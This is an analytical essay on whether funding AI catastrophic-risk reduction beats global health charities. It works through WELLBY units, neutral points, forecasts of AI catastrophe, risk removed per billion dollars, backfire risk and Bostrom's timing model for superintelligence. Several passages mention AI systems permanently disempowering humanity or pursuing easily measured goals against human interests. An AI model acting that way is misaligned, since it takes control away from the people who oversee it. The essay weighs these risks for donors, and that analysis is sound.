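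The results also depend on whether a donor judges projects one at a time or as a bundle. If their effects added together, a thousand projects like Scenario 4 would have about a 1.6 percent chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.06 percent chance of causing one. The 3 percent donor would refuse each project on its own, but under the same rule the whole bundle is worth about 43 healthy years per $1,000, more than twice the score for bed nets, if returns don't diminish in either cause.

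## The view that wellbeing units can reverse the ranking

Duffy's healthy years count the same whether the person living them is happy or miserable, while WELLBYs count how satisfied people say they are with their lives. As one reason to ask people directly, Plant and McGuire report in *The elephant in the bednet* that 45 percent of a group of elderly Swedes called themselves happy or fairly happy, even though QALYs score their states of health as worse than death.

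A death averted scores the years gained, each multiplied by the margin between the person's satisfaction and the neutral point:

**value of a life saved = years gained × (life satisfaction − neutral point)**

The fuller formula in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) also discounts later years for uncertainty and counts the benefit of sparing relatives grief. The paper's example is a person who would live another 30 years with wellbeing of 7 out of 10. Saving that life is worth 60 WELLBYs if the neutral point is 5, and 150 if it is 2.

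The satisfaction scores come from the Gallup World Poll, which asks people to place their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the rankings chapter of the World Happiness Report, averages the answers from 2023 to 2025. The Against Malaria Foundation works in Nigeria, which scores 4.8, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which scores 3.8. The simple average of all 147 countries is 5.65. Weighted by population, the average is probably nearer 5.4, because India has more than a sixth of the world's people and scores 4.5. The 5.5 used earlier for illustration is close enough to both averages.

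Plant and McGuire scored bed nets, cash transfers and therapy, but did not score any catastrophe. The AI scores and break-even points below are therefore new calculations based on the running example, in which a child saved gains 60 years and the average victim of a catastrophe loses 40.

| Neutral point | Average catastrophe victim loses | Child saved in Nigeria gains | Child saved in DR Congo gains | Break-even, Nigeria | Break-even, DR Congo |
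|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 WELLBYs | 288 | 228 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 140 | 168 | 108 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 20 | −12 | −72 | none | none |

In plain life-years, the break-even was 0.37 basis points per billion. WELLBYs lower it because the average person in the world is more satisfied than the average Nigerian, and a higher neutral point gives that difference more weight. The effect is small at low neutral points, but the Nigerian break-even falls to 0.11 at a neutral point of 4.5 and to zero at 4.8. Above 4.8, saving a Nigerian child counts as a harm under the formula, so any reduction in AI risk ranks above bed nets, as does not spending the money at all.

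Many donors will dislike a unit that values a year of a poor child's life below a year of anyone else's. Plant and McGuire reply that most of us already prefer to save someone in their twenties rather than someone in their seventies, and to relieve two days of pain rather than one. A donor who counts quality when improving lives needs a reason to ignore it when extending them. On their account, people have equal worth but gain different amounts from being saved. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't make the ladder a good measure of what a small child would gain, since the poll only interviews people aged 15 and over.

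### Charities that improve lives without lengthening them

Raising the neutral point from 0 to 2 cuts the score for bed nets in Nigeria by 42 percent and the score for AI work by 36 percent. This hardly changes how the two compare, but both fall relative to charities that make lives better without making them longer. Raising someone's satisfaction by one point for two years produces two WELLBYs wherever the neutral point is set.

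The Happier Lives Institute, where Plant and Dupret work, ranks charities this way. One of its top charities is StrongMinds, which trains lay people to run group therapy for depression in Uganda, Zambia and elsewhere. The institute's *Our Top Charities are still on top* estimates that treating one person costs $45 and produces 1.8 WELLBYs, or 40 WELLBYs per $1,000. The table gives WELLBYs per $1,000, and only its therapy row is a published result.

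| | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 2 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets in Nigeria | 58 | 34 | −2 |
| Group therapy (StrongMinds) | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| AI work at 0.1 basis points per billion (Greaves and MacAskill) | 18 | 11 | 1.6 |
| AI work at 3.3 basis points per billion (Lifland) | 595 | 379 | 54 |

At 0.1 basis points per billion, therapy beats AI work at every neutral point, by a factor of 2.2 at a neutral point of 0 and 25 at a neutral point of 5. The result at 5 is a reversal with a clear lead for global health. At Lifland's 3.3 basis points, AI work stays ahead at every neutral point, but its lead over therapy shrinks from a factor of 15 to 1.3 as the neutral point rises. AI work breaks even with therapy at 0.22 basis points per billion when the neutral point is 0, 0.35 when it is 2, and 2.5 when it is 5. Raising the neutral point therefore makes AI work look worse relative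 to therapy, although it makes AI work look better relative to bed nets.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Living review of WELLBY cost-effectiveness analyses* ranks Pure Earth's campaign against lead in cosmetics in Ghana above therapy, at 105 WELLBYs per $1,000. At a neutral point of 5, that would be almost twice Lifland's figure for AI. The Pure Earth estimate relies on two correlational studies and no trials.

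The StrongMinds estimate has better support, including a meta-analysis of randomised trials of psychotherapy, but it has fallen from 77 WELLBYs per $1,000 in 2022 to about half that now. Most of the trials measured depression or distress, so the estimate also depends on how the Happier Lives Institute converts those results. The institute treats an improvement on those scales as equal in value to an improvement of the same number of standard deviations in life satisfaction. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, decided "not (yet)" to rely on the institute's recommendations, though the institute reports that Giving What We Can called the decision "a close call". These charities are also outside the global health benchmark. For a donor who gives only to GiveWell's charities, a high neutral point does not reverse the ranking, because the value of bed nets falls faster than the value of AI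 work as the neutral point rises.

### Where the neutral point lies

Dupret and Plant collected eight survey results, which run from 0.56 to 6.05 and average 2.82. Much of the spread comes from the wording. In a British pilot survey, people asked when life stops being worth living gave an average of 1.26, while people asked where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance gave 5.30. The UK Treasury's guidance cites a value of 2 from an unpublished survey of 75 people. At the overall average of 2.82, AI work needs 0.27 basis points per billion to match bed nets in Nigeria and 0.46 to match therapy.

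Researchers got the lowest figure by asking 70 people in Ghana and Kenya at what point on the ladder life becomes worse than dying. The sample is tiny, but it is the only one from the region where most of the benchmark's money goes. Using this figure gives bed nets nearly their full value.

If wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life, then someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied has zero wellbeing, which supports putting the neutral point at 5, the middle of the scale. No theory supports numbers such as 2 or 3. A neutral point of 0 would imply that no life could be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0.

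The objection to a neutral point of 5 is that the formula then counts an extra year of life as a loss for the average person in any country with an average score below 5. That includes 46 of the 147 countries that Helliwell and colleagues rank, among them India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria. Neutral points above 5.5 have more extreme implications. At 6.05, the highest of the survey results, the average person in the world scores below the neutral point, so the death of everyone alive would count as an improvement. Few people would accept that conclusion about their own country or the world.

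Defenders of a high neutral point have some replies. Plant and McGuire point out that people who give to the poor because poverty is very bad already believe that poor people's lives go worse. They also suggest that a donor could have a duty to save a life even if the extra years would be bad for the person, in which case the score would not include that duty. Their third reply is that scores may rise. Satisfaction in the countries where the Against Malaria Foundation works had been rising by 0.04 points a year, so they credited the people saved with a score of 4.95 over the rest of their lives, although the families receiving nets were probably closer to 4 at the time.

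That trend matters a lot when a country's score is close to the neutral point. If Nigeria's score rose by 0.04 a year from today's 4.8, a child saved now would average about 6.0 over 60 years, and the extra years would count as good even with a neutral point of 5. If the rest of the world improved at the same pace, the break-even would return to 0.28. But such a rise isn't guaranteed. Malawi's score has fallen by more than a point since 2006–2010, to 3.3.

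The best reply, though, is to accept most of the objection. Dupret and Plant suggest that different measures may need different neutral points. A 5 on a happiness scale plausibly means neither happy nor unhappy, and people who put the neutral point for satisfaction near 2 may be saying that at 2 they would expect to be neither. The two measures can differ widely. In the figures Plant and McGuire used, average life satisfaction in Rwanda was about 3, yet 90 percent of Rwandans said they were happy or very happy. Applying a neutral point of 5 to ladder scores then looks like a mistake about the scale, and the negative scores for bed nets are weak evidence about whether Nigerian children have lives worth saving.

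### Three accounts of why death is bad

Multiplying the margin by all the years lost assumes that death is bad because of the life it takes away. Philosophers call this view deprivationism, and it favors saving the youngest. Its proponents have to choose a moment when death starts to be bad, which is awkward. If they choose birth, the loss from a death jumps from zero just before birth to seventy years just after.

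The **time-relative interest account**, the view of small children's deaths mentioned in the discussion of Lewis's estimate, makes the change gradual. It holds that a child's stake in her future grows with her psychological connection to it. Plant and McGuire model this connection as growing steadily until it is complete at age 5, 15 or 25. A five-year-old who dies with 65 years ahead of her then loses the equivalent of 65, 21 or 12 years of life.

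On the third account, **Epicureanism**, death isn't bad for the person who dies. Epicurus argued that nothing can be bad for someone who doesn't exist. Dying may hurt, and the survivors may grieve, but missing the years they would have lived doesn't harm the person who died.

Plant and McGuire applied all three to the Against Malaria Foundation. Their results are in WELLBYs per $1,000. Their 2022 inputs, which include a cost of about $3,000 per death averted, are more favorable to bed nets than those in the running example.

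| Account | Neutral point 0 | Neutral point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Deprivationism | 90 | 6 |
| Time-relative, full connection at 5 | 56 | 6 |
| Time-relative, full connection at 25 | 44 | 6 |
| Epicureanism | 7 | 7 |

Therapy scored 77 at the time and cash transfers 8, so bed nets came first only under deprivationism with a neutral point below 1. That threshold rises to about 1.4 with today's lower estimate for therapy and the bed nets in Nigeria from the running example. The Happier Lives Institute itself later named the Against Malaria Foundation a top charity alongside StrongMinds.

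The fall in the time-relative rows looks too small. Plant and McGuire say that 58 percent of people who die of malaria are under five, with an average age of one and a half, and that the rest are 46 on average. Their published totals match a calculation that gives every victim 50 more years, but someone aged 46 who would live to 70 has only 24. If all victims would otherwise live to 70 and full connection comes at age 5, bed nets keep 44 percent of their life-saving value instead of 59 percent. Plant and McGuire report that simulating the whole range of ages made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

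### What the time-relative account does for AI work

A catastrophe kills people of all ages, most of them old enough to count in full. The next table shows the results for both causes under this account, with a neutral point of 2 and bed nets in Nigeria as the global health example. It uses the simple population from earlier, in which everyone lives to 80 and every age is equally common.

| Account | Years counted for a child saved at 18 months | Years counted for the average catastrophe victim | Break-even if all those saved are infants | Break-even with Plant and McGuire's ages |
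|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivationism | 60 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Full connection at 5 | 18 | 38 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Full connection at 15 | 6 | 33 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Full connection at 25 | 3.6 | 29 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

For a charity that saves only infants, the break-even can fall by a factor of twelve. AI work at 0.1 basis points per billion then goes from trailing by a factor of 2.9 to leading by a factor of 4.1, which still counts as close. For bed nets the shift is only about threefold, because many of the people they save are adults. AI work therefore gains most from this account when it is compared with vitamin A supplements and infant vaccination. A donor who holds the account could respond by switching to a different health charity instead of moving to AI work.

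Plant and McGuire raise a hard case for the account. A pregnant woman can take a drug that treats her illness but will cause severe birth defects. If the foetus has almost no stake in its future, taking the drug seems only slightly wrong, and few people believe that. A defender can answer that the injured child will grow up, acquire a full stake in her life and suffer from the injury, whereas after an early death nobody ever acquires that stake. This answer works for injuries, but a donor still has to choose an age of full connection, and raising it from 5 to 25 cuts the value of saving an infant to a fifth.

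### If death is no loss to the person who dies

On the Epicurean account, the published figure for bed nets falls to about 7 WELLBYs per $1,000. Of these, 4.3 come from higher earnings later in life and 2.4 from sparing relatives' grief. Therapy's score is unchanged, and it ranks first by a wide margin.

AI work does worse than either. A catastrophe that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to grieve or to earn less, so averting it would benefit people alive today only by sparing them the pain of dying. At 1 basis point per billion, AI work would match therapy if each averted catastrophe spared everyone alive a loss of 49 WELLBYs, or about ten years at five points lower life satisfaction. Decades of misery under a hostile AI could cause a loss that large, but sudden extinction could not. An Epicurean who also held the total view would still count the good lives that extinction prevents,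 because the Epicurean argument concerns only the harm that death does to those who die.

Nearly everyone thinks their own death would be bad for them, which is the obvious objection. Epicureans answer with three puzzles that Plant and McGuire set out, and deprivationists have a reply to each:

- **Experience.** Nothing seems good or bad for us unless we experience it, and the dead experience nothing. But a man whose friends secretly despise him seems to be worse off, even if he never finds out.
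- **Time.** Death isn't bad for us while we are alive, and afterwards we aren't there for it to be bad for. The deprivationist compares a whole shorter life with a whole longer one, and that comparison needs no particular moment at which the loss occurs.
- **Symmetry.** Not existing before birth did us no harm, so not existing after death shouldn't either. But someone who dies at 30 could have lived to 80, while it is doubtful that anyone could have been born fifty years earlier and been the same person.

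Philosophers still disagree about all three replies. A more practical problem is that strong Epicureanism gives no reason, for the victim's own sake, to pull a drowning stranger out of a river. An Epicurean can reasonably answer that we have a duty to rescue people who want to live, whether or not death would harm them. But that duty would also cover children with malaria, so a WELLBY total that leaves it out would not be a good enough reason to put therapy first.

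Plant and McGuire think few people accept strong Epicureanism, and that more may accept a weaker form in which death is bad but living well matters more than living long. They didn't model the weaker form. At a neutral point of 2, bed nets in Nigeria score below therapy even when every added year counts in full. AI work at 1 basis point per billion scores 115 WELLBYs per $1,000, and therapy scores higher if a donor gives added years less than 35 percent of their full weight. At Lifland's 3.3 basis points, the weight would have to fall below 11 percent.

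## How much risk a further billion dollars removes

Lewis's figures imply that a further billion dollars would remove about 0.01 basis points of risk, while Lifland's imply 3.3 basis points. The choice between these estimates affects the ranking more than any change of unit except counting the whole future. Every estimate of this kind multiplies the probability of a catastrophe by the share of that probability that the next billion dollars would remove. Researchers have asked thousands of people about the probability, but estimates of the share are mostly guesswork.

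### How likely the catastrophe is

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts spent four months forecasting and debating threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with strong records of predicting world events. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* lists their median forecasts on AI. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years.

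| AI causes | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03 percent | 1.1 percent |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent | 3 percent |
| A catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73 percent | 5 percent |
| A catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13 percent | 12 percent |

To match bed nets when only people alive today are counted, a further billion dollars spent on AI risk has to lower the probability of extinction by 0.24 basis points. That is 0.6 percent of the extinction risk superforecasters estimate, or 0.08 percent of the risk experts estimate.

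The timing of the risk also matters to a donor who counts only people alive today. Nearly all of the superforecasters' risk falls after 2050, when many of those people will have died of something else. In the simple population used earlier, where everyone lives to 80, an average of about 39 percent of them would still be alive between 2050 and 2100. For this donor, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent risk is equivalent to a 0.16 percent chance of extinction tomorrow, and the experts' 3 percent is equivalent to 1.7 percent. The gap between the two groups widens from eightfold to tenfold.

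Other groups have given higher numbers. Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, cites a survey published in 2024 of 2,778 researchers who had presented work at leading AI conferences. Their median was 5 percent and their mean about 9 percent. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a good record, put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 25 percent in 2022, and one of its members wrote in May 2026 that its current forecasts would probably be in that region. (Hazem had credited the team with 0.75 percent by mistake. He now stands by his calculation only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply.)

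None of these groups has a track record on the question that matters. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within a few years. AI researchers know the technology but have no special skill in forecasting, and the members of Samotsvety chose to work on the subject, perhaps because they were already worried about it. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* points out that the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT, and suggests that the same forecasters might now expect the danger sooner. A few percent seems a reasonable working figure, with 0.38 percent as a low case, but the estimates range from 0.38 to 25 percent, a factor of 66.

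### Risk removed per doubling of effort

The usual way to estimate the second number comes from a comment on Taylor (2022), *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*. Taylor had divided the field's chance of success by the number of people in it. The commenter objected that a newcomer adds less than the average member, since a field of 500 people surely has more than half the chance of a field of 1,000. The commenter proposed instead that each doubling of total effort removes the same percentage of the risk, and suggested 5 to 10 percent as a reasonable guess. Hazem uses 5 percent.

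Suppose the world will have spent $3 billion on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. A further billion raises the total to $4 billion, which is 0.415 of a doubling. At 5 percent per doubling, it removes about 2.1 percent of the risk. If the risk is 5 percent, or 500 basis points, the billion removes about 10 basis points. In general, with *S* for the total in billions of dollars:

**risk reduction per billion = risk × share removed per doubling × log₂(1 + 1/*S*)**

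The table keeps the 5 percent per doubling and varies the other two inputs. The results are in basis points per billion.

| Probability of catastrophe | $3 billion total | $30 billion total | $300 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38 percent | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 3 percent | 6.2 | 0.7 | 0.07 |
| 5 percent | 10 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| 25 percent | 52 | 5.9 | 0.6 |

If every catastrophe happened soon and killed everyone, AI work would save more people alive today than bed nets wherever the entry is above 0.24. Even the superforecasters' risk estimate is high enough to pass that threshold at a total of $3 billion, but the AI researchers' 5 percent is too low at $300 billion.

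Nobody knows the relevant total, because it includes future spending. *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter* puts worldwide funding at $100 million to $200 million, presumably per year. At that pace, $3 billion would last fifteen years or more. But the field is growing. Hazem cites a September 2025 count of about 1,100 people, 600 of them in technical work, which is growing by about 21 percent a year. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* puts the number of people at around 2,000. AI companies also pay their own safety staff. If a donor expects those companies or governments to spend heavily on safety later, one of the right-hand columns applies. Those columns also fit Todd's expectation of tens or hundreds of billions.

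Extra money may also not lead to more research. Applications to MATS, a large training programme for AI safety researchers, have been growing by a factor of 1.8 a year, while the number of working researchers grows by a factor of only 1.25. More funding could create jobs for some of the remaining applicants, but it would help less if the field is short of experienced supervisors.

The 5 percent figure also implies how much risk the field has already removed. Growing from one person to 1,100 takes about ten doublings. If each removed 5 percent of the remaining risk, together they would have removed about 40 percent of the risk that a lone researcher would have faced. At 10 percent per doubling, the total would be about 65 percent. Someone who doubts that AI safety has achieved anything like this would need to use a lower number, or believe that the early doublings did less than the later ones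 will.

The second option is plausible. Another commenter on Taylor's estimate argued that nobody can specify how talent turns into results in a field like this. A researcher might make no progress alone but succeed with an organisation's support, in which case returns would rise for a while before falling. In the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, one participant thought returns might increase slightly over the first $100 million or the first 100 people. The field passed both marks some time ago, so this uncertainty affects estimates of what past work achieved more than estimates of what the next billion will achieve.

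### Published estimates on one scale

The most detailed published calculation is in a paper about something else. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, wanted to know whether preparing to grow food without sunlight, after a nuclear war for instance, does more for the long-term future than AI safety does. They needed a figure for AI safety to compare it with, and adapted an older model. With the mean of each input, the steps are:

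1. The probability of an AI catastrophe is about 5.4 percent. This mixes two methods, one that takes AI's share of all existential risk and one that estimates AI risk directly.
2. About 500 people will be working on safety when dangerous systems arrive.
3. Doubling all their work would avert a further 3 percent of the bad outcomes. The range is 0.1 to 10 percent.
4. Under logarithmic returns, the first person added achieves 1.4 times the average of the 500 added by a doubling.
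5. Each person who joins now leads to 2.3 people in the eventual field, counting the person who joined.
6. A career costs $6 million.

Multiplying these inputs gives a risk reduction of about 10 in a million per career, or 17 basis points per billion dollars. This estimate applies after the first $3 billion of spending, the cost of 500 careers at $6 million each. Denkenberger and colleagues report a range of 0.2 to 100 basis points, with a logarithmic midpoint of about 4. In their papers on this and related disasters, the median is roughly $2.5 million for each one-in-a-million reduction in risk. The mean is about four times the median because a few very favorable combinations of inputs pull it up. Donors who go by expected value should use the mean, which gives those combinations a lot of weight.

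Two of the model's inputs now look generous or dated. As the paper notes, the model leaves out the cost of the 1.3 extra people each recruit brings in. Including their pay would cut the mean estimate of risk removed from 17 basis points to about 7.6. The assumed field of 90 to 1,000 people is also smaller than the actual field in 2025. If 5,000 people are working in it when the danger comes, the mean falls from 17 basis points to 1.7.

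The paper also converts its result into a cost of $16 to $12,000 per present life saved. It assumes that the catastrophe kills 9 billion people, so this range implies that a billion dollars removes between 0.09 and 69 basis points of risk. That is somewhat less favorable than the range the paper gives for risk itself, probably because the cost per life comes from an earlier version of the model.

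A newer figure comes from Impact List, a website that ranks people by the expected value of their donations. According to *Introducing Impact List*, the site's default assumptions make AI risk the most cost-effective cause. A commenter who works on resilient foods gave the site's cost estimate as about $1.2 million per one-in-a-million reduction in risk, or 8 basis points per billion dollars, and thought it agreed well with the $2.5 million figure. *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* uses 3.95 basis points per billion for effective altruists' spending on longtermism and catastrophic risks in general.

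Other writers count careers instead of dollars. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. If 100,000 people would together remove 20 percentage points of risk and returns are logarithmic, one more career averts 49 microdooms. If going from 350 to 10,000 people would remove 10 points and returns are linear, one more career averts 10. In the pessimistic case in *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, 10,000 people working for 20 years have a 1 percent chance of cutting the risk by one percentage point. In its median case, 2,500 people working for five years have a 50 percent chance of cutting it by five.

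The table converts the careers at $6 million each and the years of work at an assumed $200,000.

| Source | Basis points per billion |
|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues, risk | 0.2 to 100, median about 4 |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, present lives | 0.09 to 69 |
| Impact List | 8 |
| *Social impact of the donations of the 10 richest people* | 4 |
| *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* | 17 to 82 |
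| *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* | 0.025 to 100 |

If a further billion dollars removes 4 basis points of risk, AI work beats bed nets by a factor of 16 when value is measured in present lives. If it removes 8, the factor is 33. Several of these estimates fall between 4 and 8, but I wouldn't take that as strong evidence that the true figure does too.

The people who estimate how much risk a further billion dollars removes belong to a small community and borrow each other's inputs. In the most detailed model, the only input that bears on tractability is a guess that spans a factor of 100.

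Trazzi (2025) asked in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* for estimates of what $10 million to a particular AI safety group would achieve, and the replies mostly explained why such estimates were rare. Michael Dickens, who helped build Rethink Priorities' model, wrote that anyone could produce a rough figure, but readers would disagree widely about the inputs, and changing them would radically change the answer. Claire Zabel, a grantmaker who had worked at GiveWell, mentioned a health study that took eight years from start to publication. AI safety methods can come into and go out of fashion in less time. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, does use cost-effectiveness estimates. Nanda thought the most anyone could usefully say was what an extra million dollars would do under a given set of assumptions.

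### When safety work backfires

All the figures above are based on the assumption that safety work helps. Denkenberger and colleagues leave out the chance that the work does harm because it applies to resilient foods as well as to AI safety, and they see no reason why it should affect one more than the other. That is a fair simplification for their comparison, but not for a comparison with bed nets, whose main effects researchers have measured in trials.

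Critics of the field say it could do harm in several ways. Dickens believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. A commenter on Taylor adds that researchers may give decision-makers a false sense of safety, publish dangerous ideas to advance their careers, or fix the small failures that would otherwise have alerted the world to a large one. The scientist Michael Nielsen claims that worry about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind and OpenAI. The same commenter quotes Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, who did not endorse Nielsen's claim but said that effective altruists had hardly grappled with the possibility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk, went further in a comment on Hazem's estimate, writing that the whole difficulty is making one's impact positive, since even useless work does harm by taking up attention.

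In Rethink Priorities' 2023 model, each simulation randomly selects whether a project does nothing, lowers the risk or raises it. Another commenter on Hazem's estimate quotes the default settings for a small AI project: a 96.4 percent chance of no effect, a 70 percent chance that an effect, if there is one, is good, and a figure of 30 percent for the harm if the effect is bad.

Suppose the 30 percent means that a backfire does 30 percent as much harm as a success would have done good, as in Duffy's projects, and that a success removes 100 basis points of risk per billion dollars. The chance of success is 3.6 percent × 70 percent, or 2.52 percent, and the chance of a backfire is 1.08 percent. Successes reduce expected risk by 2.52 basis points and backfires add back 0.32, which leaves a reduction of 2.2. Backfires therefore lower the project's expected value by only about an eighth. The next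 table varies the two assumptions about harm.

| Chance that an effect is good | Harm is 30 percent of a success | Harm equals a success | Harm is three times a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3.1 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| 70 percent | 2.2 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| 50 percent | 1.3 | 0 | −3.6 |

The commenter's wording also allows a harsher reading, in which a backfire raises the existing risk of extinction by 30 percent. A success would then have to cut that risk by about 13 percent to cancel the expected harm, which is far more than anyone expects of a small project.

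The risk of backfire seldom reduces AI work's large lead over bed nets to a small one. Suppose a billion dollars removes 4 basis points of risk if it succeeds and adds as much if it backfires. Measured in present lives, AI work then stays ahead as long as the chance of success is above about 52 percent. Below 50 percent, only two points lower, it is worse than doing nothing. A donor who is confident that a project helps can mostly ignore backfire, but one who isn't should settle that question before estimating anything else. Taylor thought the harms would have to be very bad to outweigh a real chance of averting extinction, but a backfire that raises the chance of extinction has equally large stakes.

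The possibility of harm also makes the model's results hard to interpret. Rethink Priorities found that, with a long future and the model's standard 150,000 simulations, the expected value of such projects is positive in some runs and negative in others. For a project with a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction and a 1 in 300,000 chance of causing it, a run would contain an average of 1.5 preventions and 0.5 disasters, and disasters would outnumber preventions in about one run in eight. Billions of simulations remove this noise, as would an exact calculation.

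The model draws each input independently, and running more simulations can't correct for any connection between them that it leaves out. Rethink Priorities notes that if projects were more likely to backfire in the worlds where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be massively negative, though it knows of no particular reason to expect that. The model's default projects also call for caution. One commenter asked why the model made a very large AI project more likely to achieve nothing than a small one. A member of the team agreed with the commenter's reasoning and said that some of the defaults would probably be updated.

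### Which catastrophes a unit registers

A donor also has to ask which outcomes the probability covers. Extinction counts as a loss whether the unit is lives, life-years or share of future value, but a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive counts only under the last.

The published numbers mix up extinction and other permanent catastrophes. The tournament's 0.38 and 3 percent are for extinction. The surveyed AI researchers gave estimates for extinction together with similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Denkenberger and colleagues define an AI catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential. This can happen slowly and without mass death, for example if powerful systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. Yet their cost per life of $16 to $12,000 assumes that the catastrophe kills 9 billion people,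 so it is too low unless nearly every such catastrophe is also an extinction. Hazem cites a 2025 RAND report that found killing every human would be very hard, even for an AI that started a nuclear war.

In the next table, a billion dollars always reduces the risk of catastrophe by 4 basis points, and only the type of catastrophe varies. The figures for share of future value assume that losing control of AI destroys nearly all of that value.

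| The averted catastrophes | Basis points that count in present lives | AI's lead over bed nets | Basis points that count in share of future value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All kill everyone | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Half kill everyone; half end human control without deaths | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| One in ten kills everyone; the rest end human control without deaths | 0.4 | 1.6 | 4 |
| All kill a tenth of humanity, which then recovers | 0.4 | 1.6 | close to 0 |

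The last two rows are equally bad if we count only present lives, but one is nearly the worst possible outcome for the future and the other is a temporary setback.

Donors who count present lives should therefore start with forecasts of extinction and add the deaths from smaller disasters. The superforecasters' median forecasts imply about a 1.75 percent chance of AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity without ending it, though subtracting one median from another is only approximate. If these catastrophes kill exactly a tenth, they add the equivalent of 0.18 percentage points to the 0.38 percent risk of extinction. If they kill half on average, they add 0.88 points. Under the same two assumptions, the experts' 3 percent risk of extinction rises to the equivalent of 3.9 percent or 7.5 percent. Counting smaller disasters matters most to people who think extinction very unlikely,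 for whom it could more than triple the expected number of deaths.

Donors who measure impact as a share of future value need a forecast of permanent loss, which the tournament's two questions don't provide. The survey's 5 percent comes closer. To these donors, smaller disasters matter only if they do lasting damage, for example by leaving civilisation less able to handle the next danger.

A further billion dollars may also reduce the probability of some of these outcomes more than others. Research on keeping AI systems under human control bears directly on permanent disempowerment, while a measure that stops an AI from helping someone build a biological weapon mainly prevents deaths. The same billion could therefore rank well in one unit and poorly in another, even among people who agree on its overall effectiveness.

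WELLBYs fall in between. They would record a loss of control that made people miserable, even if nobody died, because life satisfaction would drop. But if people kept living comfortably under systems they could no longer overrule, their reported satisfaction might not change, and every unit that counts only present people's lives, years or wellbeing would record almost no loss.

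## Whether AI's effect on the length of present lives should count

The life-year counts so far are based on ordinary lifespans. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might lengthen lives by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If so, people alive today would lose much more in a catastrophe than the 40 years they have left on average. Delaying superintelligence would also lose years of life, because some people would die before the treatments arrived.

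In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people now alive should want superintelligence launched. He leaves out people not yet born, on whom his argument in *Astronomical Waste* depended. He thinks building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette.

### How a 97 percent risk can raise life expectancy

In rich countries, a healthy person in their early twenties has a 0.05 to 0.08 percent chance of dying in a given year. Someone whose risk stayed at about 0.07 percent forever would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Bostrom assumes that aligned superintelligence, meaning one that does what people want, could bring everyone's death rate down to that level. Suppose that launching it has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, and that never launching it leaves people with 40 years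 each. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

**(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40**

This is true for any *p* below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. The limit is so high because the assumed gain is so large. If AI raised life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33 percent, or to 67 percent if life also became twice as good.

### When waiting is worth it

The choice isn't only between now and never, because safety work may reduce the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a constant rate *m₀* (1 in 40 a year) before the launch and *m₁* (1 in 1,400) after it, while the risk falls at a rate *r*. Each year of delay means that some people die too early to benefit, but it improves the odds for the rest. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to:

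**p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If safety work removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the threshold is 19 percent. A world that starts at 20 percent should therefore wait eight months. If safety work removes only 1 percent a year, the threshold is 69 percent, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

The waiting times in the next table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that safety work removes 10 percent of the risk a year. Each column after the second adds one assumption to those in the column before it.

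| Risk if launched today | Basic model | Later years discounted at 3 percent | Life after AI is twice as good | Extra years have diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | no wait | no wait | no wait | no wait |
| 20 percent | 8 months | 2.6 years | no wait | 1.1 years |
| 50 percent | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80 percent | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |

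Discounting future years lengthens the wait for AI because most of the benefit lies centuries away. If life is better after AI, the wait is shorter. If additional years have diminishing value, ten more years matter more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390, so people are less willing to risk the years they already have.

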